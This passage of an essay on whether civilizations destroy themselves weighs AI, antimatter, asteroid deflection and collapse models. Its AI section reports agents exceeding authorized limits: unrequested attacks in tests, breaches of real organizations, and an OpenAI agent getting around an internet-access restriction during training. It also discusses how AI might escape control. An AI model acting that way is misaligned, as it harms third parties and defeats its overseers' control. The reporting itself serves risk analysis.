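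Real networks have defenders who watch for intruders and shut them out. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* reports that AISI could not determine whether the model was able to attack well-defended systems. Models have improved since then. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "critical" level of cyber risk and limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

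Even a very successful cyberattack would be unlikely to end a civilization. Engineers can restore computers from backups, operate many machines by hand and use the same AI models to find and repair weaknesses. To cause a global collapse, an attack would have to disable electricity, water and food supplies in most of the world for so long that repair became impossible, which is far harder than attacking a company network in a simulation.

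Biology is more dangerous in principle, because a pathogen spreads by itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in biology. The randomized trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps scientists take to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless kind used in gene therapy.

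All the participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use leading language models without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Four of the 77 (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The trial found no significant effect on its main outcome, but nine successes were too few to rule out a sizeable one. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or making success 2.6 times as likely.

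The group with AI did somewhat better on smaller measures. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

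In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. If AI increased the number of capable attackers by the same factor, a yearly risk of 1% would rise to 1.4%, or to 2.6% at the top of the range.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial of the much stronger 2026 models has appeared. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Beginners may also be the wrong group to study, since trained biologists can already do the practical work and might gain more from expert advice.

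Being able to produce a virus in a laboratory is not enough to end civilization. The virus would also have to be very deadly and very contagious, and spread faster than governments could isolate people or develop vaccines. Hong and colleagues' trial tested none of these further requirements.

### Systems beyond their makers' control

The danger can also come from the AI system itself, without a person or government misusing it or trusting it too much. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can never fully control a superintelligence, and that partial control isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Even if perfect control is impossible, it doesn't follow that control would fail often or that a failure would do great damage.

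Failures on a small scale have already happened. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it took OpenAI about a week to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during wrongly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as running programs and using websites.)

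The problem may grow as models become more capable. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and the public version has the filters switched on. OpenAI later shelved the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

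Exceeding the limits of a task is very different from what Bailey feared, which was a second species with lasting goals of its own that would compete with humanity for resources. The agents in these incidents were carrying out tests that people had set, on computers that people owned, and the companies were able to stop them. To become a danger to civilization, a system would have to obtain computers its makers could not reach, pay for or steal electricity to run them, and survive a determined attempt to switch it off everywhere. Nobody has observed a system doing all this. The delay in tracing the July attack is still a warning, because people can't switch off a system until they know it has escaped.

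### The pace of capability and the pace of rules

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a system's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and Mythos Preview at least 16. METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months.

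METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its results for recent models by up to 20%. It considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, so it can no longer measure the best models well. The tasks are mostly in software, and a system fails about half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. A long horizon therefore does not mean that a system can do a whole job without supervision.

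Still, few institutions could keep up with such growth. Even the guidelines on combining DNA took four years, and a time horizon that doubled every four months would grow about 4,000-fold in that time. Kaplan's warning about extrapolation applies here too, but the pacing problem would be severe even if progress were much slower.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That same summer, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

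Elsewhere, the new commitments depend on goodwill. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. President Trump also said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

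The developers acted sooner. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, after an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, the company said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved outside tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies.

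Rules are well behind capability, and in that respect this record supports the second premise. No government ordered any of the pauses, and companies can withdraw voluntary promises, as Anthropic did in February. The accord has no penalties, and an incident channel between the United States and China does not limit what either country builds. Little in these arrangements would prevent a company from resuming paused work if it believed a rival was about to overtake it.

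But the response was fast by historical standards. Within three months of the July attack, developers had paused training, six companies had accepted outside audits in principle, and the two leading AI powers had agreed to talk. The first binding limit on nuclear tests took 18 years. The EU's enforcement powers arrived less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, about as quickly as the guidelines on combining DNA. The pauses also show that companies can stop training even during an arms race, because an incident can raise their own estimate of the danger and pausing may then look better than continuing.

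The hopeful reading depends on people getting clear warnings and surviving them. The incidents of 2026 did limited damage, and the companies published accounts of them, so governments had something definite to respond to. Governance might weaken without any such warning if officials left a little more of their analysis to AI each year and companies kept shortening their safety tests.

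## Antimatter and the energies needed for starflight

In popular versions of the self-destruction argument, antimatter and weaponised AI are both inventions that might escape control. Antimatter's dangers are easier to calculate than AI's because they depend on well-tested physics and on how much antimatter anyone can make and store.

### The energy in one gram

Antimatter consists of antiparticles, which have the same mass as ordinary particles but the opposite charge. An antiproton, for example, is the negatively charged counterpart of a proton. When the two meet, they annihilate each other and their mass turns into energy. For one gram of antimatter and one gram of matter, Einstein's formula gives

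E = mc² = 0.002 kg × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² = 1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules

A gram of antimatter annihilating with a gram of ordinary matter releases energy equal to about 43 kilotons of TNT, nearly three times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Half of this energy comes from the ordinary matter, which a bomb could take from its surroundings. Estimates of about 20 kilotons per gram include only the antimatter's half. Splitting uranium, by comparison, turns only about 0.1% of its mass into energy. The blast would be somewhat weaker than 43 kilotons because neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, would carry away some of the energy.

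### Making antimatter

Antiparticles are thinly scattered in nature, so a gram of antimatter would have to be made. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, makes antiprotons by firing protons at a metal target. Each proton carries about 30 times the energy contained in its own mass, but a million collisions yield only about four antiprotons. Making each antiproton therefore takes roughly seven million times the energy in its mass. With further losses, the total is about a billion times that energy, according to an older CERN estimate.

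At that rate, making one gram would take 25 million billion kilowatt-hours, or about 800 years of the world's present electricity generation. By the same estimate, CERN had made less than 10 nanograms of antimatter in total. Annihilating all of it would have released less energy than half a kilogram of TNT.

Today's output is tiny too. According to CERN's *Antimatter*, its Antimatter Factory delivers about 400 million slow antiprotons an hour, and the experiments capture about a tenth of them. A year of non-stop running would deliver about six trillionths of a gram, enough to light a 100-watt bulb for five seconds. At that rate, a gram would take about 170 billion years, or 12 times the age of the universe. CERN earlier estimated one billion years, assuming all its accelerators made only antimatter.

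Most of this obstacle comes from inefficiency, which engineers might reduce. A perfectly efficient factory would need only 50 million kilowatt-hours per gram, or about $5 million of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If yearly output doubled every five years, it would reach one gram in a little under two centuries. Nobody has shown that such growth is possible, but two centuries is much less than the 500 years a civilization may need to found independent settlements. Antimatter would still only store energy that its makers had obtained elsewhere.

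### Storing and moving it

Antiprotons annihilate when they touch a container's wall or a stray gas molecule, so physicists hold them with magnetic and electric fields in a near-perfect vacuum. Christian Smorra, who leads the project to transport them, told Duncombe (2026) in *What the truck* that an antiproton lasts about a second in a standard vacuum of 10⁻⁹ millibar. To keep one for several months, his team needed a pressure ten million times lower.

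On 24 March 2026, the BASE collaboration loaded a one-tonne trap holding 92 antiprotons onto a truck and drove it around the CERN site for half an hour. CERN Courier's *Antimatter hits the road* (2026) describes the trip as the first controlled and reversible transport of antimatter. The collaboration's *Antiproton storage and transport records achieved* (2026) reports that the truck covered about eight kilometres without losing any antiprotons, and that the team then kept them for more than a month. The pressure in the trap stayed below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ millibar. A fixed trap at CERN has held antiprotons for more than a year.

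The next goal is a ten-hour drive to a laboratory in Düsseldorf. The trap's superconducting magnet must stay below 8.2 kelvin throughout, so the truck may need a generator to run a cooler, according to Physics World's *Researchers at CERN transport antiprotons by truck in world first experiment*. The cargo is harmless. If all 92 antiprotons had annihilated on the road, they would have released about 30 billionths of a joule, far less than it takes to press a key on a keyboard.

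Even a better vacuum would not make it possible to store a gram this way. CERN's largest traps hold about a billion antiprotons, and a gram contains 600 trillion times as many. Antiprotons also repel one another, so squeezing a gram of them into a sphere one metre in radius would take at least 4 × 10¹⁹ joules, more than 200,000 times the energy their annihilation would release.

A bomb would therefore need electrically neutral antimatter, such as antihydrogen, in which a positron (the electron's antiparticle) orbits an antiproton. Antihydrogen is slightly magnetic, so a specially shaped magnetic field can hold it. CERN makes up to 3,000 atoms an hour and can store them for up to 100 hours. It estimates that present technology could hold about 100,000 at once. A gram of antihydrogen would contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms.

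### Why nuclear weapons already fill the role

Even a working antimatter bomb would add little to what states already have. In *Will Antimatter Destroy the World?*, Wolchover quotes the CERN physicist Rolf Landua, who asked why anyone would build a 20-kiloton antihydrogen bomb when the superpowers already own hydrogen bombs a thousand times as powerful. The 15-megaton Castle Bravo bomb of 1954 released about as much energy as 350 grams of antimatter would.

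An antimatter bomb would also be more dangerous to its owner than a nuclear weapon, because it would explode whenever its magnets or vacuum failed. A nuclear weapon explodes only if its parts work together precisely. A state that used antimatter bombs to deter an enemy would have to keep every bomb's containment working without interruption for decades.

Los Alamos National Laboratory suggests that antimatter might replace conventional fuels, batteries and weapons if it became cheap and plentiful in the distant future. For now, antimatter adds little to the argument that civilizations destroy themselves with their own inventions, because a civilization able to make it by the gram would probably have had nuclear weapons for a long time.

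### The energy of a starship

The same concentration of energy makes antimatter attractive as rocket fuel, and this leads to a stronger version of the argument. Any ship that reaches the stars quickly must carry an enormous amount of energy in its motion, whatever fuel it uses. At speeds well below that of light, the kinetic energy is

E = ½mv²

| Craft | Speed (share of light speed) | Kinetic energy | TNT equivalent | Time to the nearest star |
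|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg probe | 1% | 4.5 × 10¹³ J | 11 kilotons | 420 years |
| 10 kg probe | 10% | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ J | 1.1 megatons | 42 years |
| 1,000-tonne ship | 1% | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ J | 1,100 megatons | 420 years |
| 1,000-tonne ship | 10% | 4.5 × 10²⁰ J | About 100,000 megatons | 42 years |

The fast ship's energy equals what humanity now uses in about nine months. Even with no losses, its builders would need 2.5 tonnes of antimatter to supply it. Delivering that energy over ten years of acceleration would take 1.4 terawatts, or about 40% of the world's average electricity output. If they pushed the ship with a beam of light from home, somebody could also aim that beam at a city.

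A ship leaving for another star moves away from the people who launched it, but it becomes a weapon if its crew turn it around or if it reaches an inhabited planetary system without slowing down. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would cover the distance from the Sun to the Earth in 83 minutes, leaving little time to stop it.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, uses the 10 kg probe at 1% of light speed to argue that expansion could be small and quiet. The probe would carry less energy than the Hiroshima bomb released. The danger therefore depends on how a civilization travels. Hart's imagined colonists flew at a tenth of the speed of light, but much slower craft could also cross the galaxy in the time available.

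Even a slow craft can be dangerous if it is heavy enough. People who spend four centuries on a voyage need a ship large enough for many generations. If it weighed a million tonnes, it would carry ten times as much energy at 1% of light speed as the 1,000-tonne ship does at 10%. A civilization that wanted to avoid building such weapons would have to send small machines instead of people.

### The deflection dilemma

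Asteroids carry this much energy, so a civilization can use one as a weapon long before it can build starships. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, estimated that an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would hit Earth with about 100,000 megatons of energy, as much as the fast ship. They expected such an impact to end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. A starship with the same energy might do less damage to the climate, since it would break up in the air and throw up less dust.

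To prevent an impact, engineers could explode a series of nuclear bombs near the asteroid and check its path after each one, since a single large explosion might break it apart. But anyone who can push an asteroid off a path towards Earth can also push a harmless one onto such a path, a problem known as the deflection dilemma. Sagan and Ostro admitted that steering an asteroid into Earth would be harder than steering one away, but not many times harder.

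Sagan and Ostro calculated that bombs with a total yield of about 60 megatons could steer the asteroid 1991 OA into Earth in 2070. If the asteroid is a kilometre across, the impact would release about 30,000 megatons, 500 times the energy of the bombs. They knew of no other way for a small number of nuclear weapons to destroy global civilization.

A search for dangerous asteroids would also give an attacker more asteroids to choose from. Of the 100 or so large ones known in 1994, only about one a century would pass close enough to be useful. Sagan and Ostro thought there were about 2,000 in all, enough to provide one opportunity every five years or so. Astronomers now know of nearly 900 and believe that few remain undiscovered. At the same rate, those would provide about one opportunity every 11 years.

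Sagan and Ostro estimated that natural global catastrophes happen roughly once every 500,000 years on average. Asteroid deflection technology would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the risk of a deliberate or accidental impact by more than one in 500,000 a year. They thought the risk of misuse was probably much higher than that, because people like Hitler sometimes come to power. But they had no way to measure it, and few groups could reach an asteroid and move it unnoticed.

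Sagan and Ostro recommended searching for asteroids but developing the means to deflect them only after finding one on course for Earth, since there would probably be decades of warning. This plan is weak against comets from the outer Solar System, which may arrive with only a few months' notice. Sagan and Ostro thought that any defence against these comets was beyond humanity's means and would create new risks that were even less acceptable.

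In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that posed no danger to Earth, and measurably changed its orbit without using explosives.

Some writers have extended the dilemma to the Fermi paradox, arguing that species that never learn to deflect asteroids die in an impact, and those that do learn eventually send one into their own planet. Natural impacts are too rare for this to explain the paradox well. Over the 500 years a civilization might need to found independent settlements, the chance of a natural impact causing a global catastrophe is about 0.1%, and most such impacts would leave survivors. A civilization could therefore postpone developing deflection technology until it lived on several worlds.

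Von Hoerner had worried that a planet has no outside enemy to unite it. Sagan and Ostro hoped that the threat of asteroids might do so instead.

### Deudney's case against settling space

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that colonies in space would endanger humanity rather than protect it. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* quotes his central claim: "Space colonization is likely to result in human extinction and should be avoided." He also thinks existing space activity has made nuclear war more likely. He counts long-range nuclear missiles as space weapons because they spend most of their flight above the atmosphere.

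Deudney (2023), in *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, compared the DART mission to the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi achieved in Chicago in 1942 and which led to the atomic bomb within three years. He conceded that countries on Earth would have little reason to attack one another with large asteroids, since the attacker would also suffer from the ruined climate. Settlers on Mars would not suffer from it, so Deudney expects the danger to become serious once independent colonies exist and quarrel with Earth or with each other.

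The settlement advocate Al Globus replied in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* to each of the six threats that Deudney lists.

| Threat | Deudney's reasoning | Globus's reply |
|---|---|---|
| War between worlds | Distant societies grow apart, with no authority above them | Space has ample resources, and fragile habitats give settlers reason to avoid war |
| Asteroid attack | The skills needed for defence and mining also serve attackers | Nuclear bombs are easier to aim and hide |
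| Weaker treaties | Military pressure from space undermines limits on dangerous weapons | Nobody can predict treaties centuries ahead |
| Totalitarian world government | Earth concentrates power to meet threats from space | Past totalitarian states faced no greater threats than many free ones |
| New human species | Groups that evolve apart may feel little for one another | Evolution is slow, and genetic engineering could divide people on Earth sooner |
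| Unknown dangers | More societies produce more risky inventions | True, but one disaster is less likely to kill everyone |

Globus mainly complains that Deudney never compares a future with settlements to one without them and gives no numbers. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to Globus, who does not estimate how likely any of these dangers is. He relies on the idea that settlements are insurance against a disaster on Earth.

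Globus makes the stronger case in arguing that asteroids would be poor weapons for ordinary warfare. An attacker might wait centuries for a suitable asteroid to approach a particular target, and would have to change its course years in advance. Astronomers who track asteroids would probably notice in time to deflect it. An insider might falsify the records, so Globus recommends several independent tracking systems. The delay would matter less to someone who wanted to kill everyone and did not care when.

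However, his point that nuclear bombs are better weapons than asteroids doesn't remove Deudney's main worry, which is that colonies could destroy Earth without destroying themselves. Settlers could do that with nuclear bombs too, since they would be far from the fallout and the nuclear winter.

Deudney would ban colonies on Mars and the asteroids, and would leave planetary defence to an international programme instead of single states or companies. Law & Liberty doubts that other countries could enforce such a ban against a great power seeking a lasting advantage. A federation that included the colonies from the start might be easier to accept. Deudney considers this impractical, citing failed attempts to federate the British Empire. But a radio message takes at most 22 minutes to reach Mars, while news took days or weeks to cross the United States when its constitution was written in 1787.

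According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney also applies his argument to the Fermi paradox, suggesting that aliens either spread into space and killed themselves or recognized the danger and stayed at home. As with von Hoerner's crises, a single exception would be enough to break the silence. The war would also come late, when a civilization already lived on several worlds, so to keep the sky silent it would have to destroy every self-sufficient settlement and any ship already on its way to another star.

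## How failing governance could become a lasting global collapse

Most of the disasters described so far would leave survivors who could repair the damage. According to the argument's third premise, the survivors might fail to do so because the disaster also weakens governance. Other dangers could then go unmanaged, and the harm could grow until societies break down everywhere.

### How one failure could lead to the next

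The feedback has four steps:

1. A new weapon or some other shock damages trust between states. They arm, close borders, leave treaties and share less information.
2. Problems that no state can solve alone get worse. Health officials hear of outbreaks later, exporters keep their grain in a bad year, and rivals have more trouble clearing up a false alarm.
3. The resulting epidemics, wars, climate damage and food shortages cost governments money, skilled staff and public trust.
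4. Weakened governments cooperate even less, so the problems in step 2 get worse again.

Parts of this process have happened before. In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports to protect their own people, and the world price roughly tripled within months even though harvests were good. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, about 80 countries and territories limited exports of masks, medicines and other goods.

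Whether the process ends in collapse depends on how much new damage each round causes. Suppose that every unit of damage leads to g units in the next round. If g is less than 1,

total damage = initial damage ÷ (1 − g)

A g of 0.5 doubles the harm of the original shock, and a g of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above, the damage keeps growing until something else stops it. The third premise therefore needs more than evidence of some feedback, because a moderate shock can bring down a civilization only if g stays near or above 1 for a long time.

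The clearest modern example is the period from 1914 to 1945. The First World War left governments with debts and grievances that made it hard for them to cooperate when the Great Depression began in 1929. They raised tariffs against one another, and the value of world trade fell by about two-thirds in four years. In Germany, where mass unemployment discredited the moderate parties, the Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. The war that followed killed about 3% of the world's population.

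The feedback then stopped. The victors of the Second World War founded the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and a system for lowering tariffs, and by 1950 the world economy was larger than before the war. But the League of Nations, founded after the First World War, had failed to prevent the Second, so disasters don't reliably lead to stronger institutions.

A similar period today could do more harm, because the rivals would have nuclear weapons throughout. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) cites an estimate that soot from a nuclear war could disrupt the climate enough to cause a famine affecting more than five billion people.

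### What strengthens or weakens the feedback

Tight coupling raises g. Many companies keep small stocks and rely on frequent deliveries, so a stoppage in one country can halt factories in another within days. Relying on the same few suppliers also raises g. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

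Suppose each of ten regions has a 10% chance of breaking down in a given century. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten break down is one in ten billion. If all ten instead depend completely on one supplier that has a 10% chance of failing, the chance is at least 10%.

Spare capacity lowers g because grain stores, idle hospital beds and spare transformers give people time to make repairs. Regional independence also helps, as does having several authorities with overlapping duties. Blanco and colleagues cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on such arrangements, in which other bodies can take over when one fails. But an isolated region cannot buy food after a bad harvest. Trade links spread the shock when Russia's invasion blocked Ukraine's ports in 2022, but they also helped relieve it after the United Nations and Turkey negotiated a deal that let almost 33 million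 tonnes of grain and other food out within a year.

Learning can lower g between shocks. After COVID-19, the members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics in May 2025. But the United States had already announced that it was leaving the organization, so cooperation increased in some ways and decreased in others.

### Theories of past collapse

A common theory is that past civilizations fell when damaged land could no longer feed their people. *How ecological feedbacks between human population and land cover influence sustainability* claims a general consensus for this theory, but archaeologists dispute several of the best-known cases, including Easter Island.

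The anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed a different cause in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules. They tend to use the easiest solutions first, so each addition takes more resources and achieves less. Eventually a society has no reserves left for a new emergency, and many of its people would be better off with a simpler way of life. Rome fits this account fairly well. Its emperors paid for a growing army partly by debasing the coinage, and by about 270 the main silver coin, once nearly pure, was less than 5% silver. However, the eastern half of the empire inherited the same expensive institutions and survived the western half by almost a thousand years.

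Other scholars emphasize the connections between societies. Around 1200 BC, the eastern Mediterranean suffered drought, invasion, earthquakes and broken trade routes within a few decades. The Hittite Empire disappeared, Greece's palaces burned, and Egypt survived but was weakened. This past case most resembles the third premise, although archaeologists still argue about which troubles were causes and which were effects.

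*Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* gives an evolutionary reason why cooperation between states might be weak. Cultural evolution has long favoured groups that control their surroundings and compete well with other groups, but solving global problems requires traits that benefit everyone. Like von Hoerner's remark that a planet has no outside enemy, this argument identifies an obstacle but doesn't show that people cannot overcome it. The paper describes its outlook as bleak and recommends that planners treat it as a worst case.

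None of these theories explains every case, and none has been tested against a global collapse. Past collapses were regional, and neighbours often helped survivors recover. The Greeks, for example, lost writing for about four centuries and then adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Survivors of a global collapse would have no such neighbours. But severe losses do not always bring down institutions. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but most European kingdoms, cities and universities survived.

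### Models of a population and its planet

In *The Anthropocene Generalized* (2018), Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues looked for patterns that might apply to civilizations on any planet. Their models track a population's size, the resources it uses and the state of its planet, such as its average temperature. Energy use helps the population grow but also changes the planet, which can then support fewer people. In the more complex versions, people can switch from a high-impact resource such as oil to a low-impact one such as sunlight, and planetary change can accelerate by itself.

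The University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse* describes four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Population and temperature level off | People switch to low-impact energy in time |
| Die-off | The population peaks, then settles at a fraction of that peak | It outgrows what the changed planet can support |
| Collapse without a switch | The population rises fast and then plunges | People keep using the high-impact resource |
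| Collapse despite a switch | Conditions seem to stabilize, then the population plunges | People switch too late to stop the planet from changing |

According to *How do we know there is such a thing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Frank said that sustainability, die-off and collapse were about equally likely in the model. These proportions depend on the values the researchers tried, and nobody knows how common those values are on other planets, so the result does not mean that a third of real civilizations would collapse. Frank told Scientific American that the models describe average behaviour, not the history of any particular planet.

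Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, replaced the general planet with a climate model and assumed that the civilization burns fuel for all its energy. Its population N changes according to

dN/dt = min[N R₊, R₀(Nmax − N)] − N R₋

where

R₊ = R₀(1 + (P − P₀)/ΔP) and R₋ = R₀((T − T₀)/ΔT)²

R₀ is the growth rate before industry, and Nmax is the largest population the planet can feed. P is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which rises in proportion to the population. P also represents technical progress. T is the temperature, and P₀ and T₀ are the starting values. R₊ raises growth as technology advances, R₋ lowers it as the planet warms, and the "min" slows growth as the population approaches Nmax.

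Savitch and colleagues started their model of Earth in 1820, with 1.29 billion people and 284 parts per million of carbon dioxide. They set ΔP, the increase in carbon dioxide that doubles the original growth rate, at 30 parts per million, and ΔT, the warming that cancels that growth, at 5 °C. After tuning, the model closely matched the past two centuries of population and temperature. They then moved the simulated planet to other orbits and changed its original carbon dioxide level. In a large share of cases, warming stopped population growth long before the planet was full. Planets that started with more carbon dioxide were safer, because the same emissions raised the concentration by a smaller proportion.

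The people in this model never respond to the warming. They can't reduce emissions or switch to another energy source, and Savitch and colleagues left such responses to future work. The model therefore estimates how easily an industrial society causes dangerous warming, not how often one fails to deal with it. Only crowding or heat can slow population growth in the model, whereas on Earth it has slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children.

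*Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing* describes an earlier model in which populations collapse under a wide range of conditions unless technologies that do not use up natural resources become dominant.

### The deforestation forecast

Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, reached a much gloomier result: humanity has less than a 10% chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse, even on their most optimistic estimate. They link the number of people, N, to the area of forest, R:

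dN/dt = rN(1 − N/(βR))

dR/dt = r′R(1 − R/Rc) − a₀NR

In Bologna and Aquino's model, the population grows by up to 1% a year (r) until it reaches the number of people the remaining forest can support (βR). The forest grows back by at most 0.1% a year (r′) towards its original area of 60 million square kilometres (Rc). Each person destroys a constant fraction (a₀) of the forest every year. By the time the population peaks, it has passed what they call the "no-return point", and it then falls rapidly.

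Humanity escapes in the model only if its energy use reaches the entire output of the Sun, about 40 trillion times the paper's figure for today, before the no-return point. Energy use grows in random bursts, at a rate that would double it every two years if growth never paused. In the version presented as more realistic, each square kilometre of forest supports 170 people. Escape is then impossible at that growth rate, and runs that fail reach the no-return point in 20 to 40 years on average. The chance of escape is just under 10% in a version where each square kilometre supports 700 people.

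These assumptions largely determine the result. A society could stop cutting down forests, or settle another planet, without capturing all the Sun's energy. Energy use actually grows by about 2% a year, and at that rate it would take about 1,600 years to reach that level. The assumed rate of forest loss is also too high, because it ignores new growth. The satellite survey that found 2.3 million square kilometres of loss between 2000 and 2012 also found 0.8 million of gain.

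The predictions from the version of the model that Bologna and Aquino prefer have already failed. In that version, each square kilometre of forest can support 170 people, so the 40 million square kilometres that remain could support 6.8 billion, fewer than were alive when the paper was published. In one of their examples, which starts with six billion people in 2000, the population peaks at about 6.1 billion some two decades later, but the world's actual population passed eight billion in 2022.

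### Easter Island

Bologna and Aquino took their equations from an earlier model of Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, and Frank and colleagues also drew on the island's history. In the version Jared Diamond made famous in *Collapse* (2005), the islanders cut down their trees, ran short of food, fought one another and died in large numbers before Europeans arrived in 1722. The University of Rochester says the population peaked at 10,000 between 1200 and 1500 and had fallen to about 2,000 by the eighteenth century.

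Recent evidence contradicts the population crash. A crash leaves traces in DNA because later generations descend from fewer ancestors and so share more long stretches of it. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* examined the remains of islanders who had no European ancestry and found no sign of a collapse in the 1600s. A separate study of radiocarbon dates, *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, tested four models of the island's population. There were too few dates to choose between the models, but in all of them, once fitted, the population grew fairly steadily from about 800 years ago until after Europeans arrived.

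Easter Island lost its forest, probably through both cutting and the rats that came with the first settlers. SciTechDaily's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2026) reports that annual rainfall fell by an estimated 600 to 800 millimetres from about 1550 and stayed low for more than a century, but that the islanders adapted to this severe drought. Outsiders caused the islanders' catastrophe: Peruvian slave raiders took about 1,500 people in the 1860s, smallpox followed, and by 1877 only about 110 islanders remained. Marshall's *What really happened on Easter Island?* contrasts this newer evidence with Diamond's account.

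A small or short decline might not show up in either the genomes or the radiocarbon dates. But the forest shrank without the population crash that the deforestation equations predict, so the equations fail on the island they were designed to describe. The more general idea behind Frank and colleagues' models, that a society can damage the planet that feeds it, does not depend on Easter Island, though it has lost one of its best-known examples.

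### The predictions of 1975

Past forecasts of planetary collapse can also be checked. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) repeated von Hoerner's 1975 calculations with four more decades of data.

| Limit | Date on 1975 trends | Date on newer trends |
|---|---|---|
| Population becomes infinite | 2026 | Never |
| Food runs short | 2025 | 2075–2100 at worst, probably never |
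| Waste heat warms Earth by 12 °C | 2090 | 2290 |
| Greenhouse gases warm Earth by 12 °C | Not considered | About 2300, on the highest projections |

Most of the difference comes from slower growth in population and energy use. World energy use had grown by about 2.6% a year since 1850, far below von Hoerner's 7%. Farmers had also raised their yields. If everyone ate a vegetarian diet and no food was wasted, existing cropland could feed about 17 billion people, and all suitable land could feed about 60 billion.

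A more recent forecast was also wrong. *Footprints to singularity* predicted that the world population would peak between 2018 and 2023 at 7.2 to 7.6 billion and then collapse. The population has passed 7.6 billion and is still growing.

These failures support Kaplan's warning about extrapolation, since people often change course before they reach a limit. But failed forecasts don't prove that we are safe. Von Hoerner worried about food and waste heat but overlooked greenhouse warming, which became the more urgent problem.

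Waste heat also still limits how much energy a civilization can use on Earth. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that using 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts from non-solar sources, about 1,100 times what humanity uses now, would warm Earth by 12 °C. Slower growth would only delay reaching that limit.

### How often a civilization might recover

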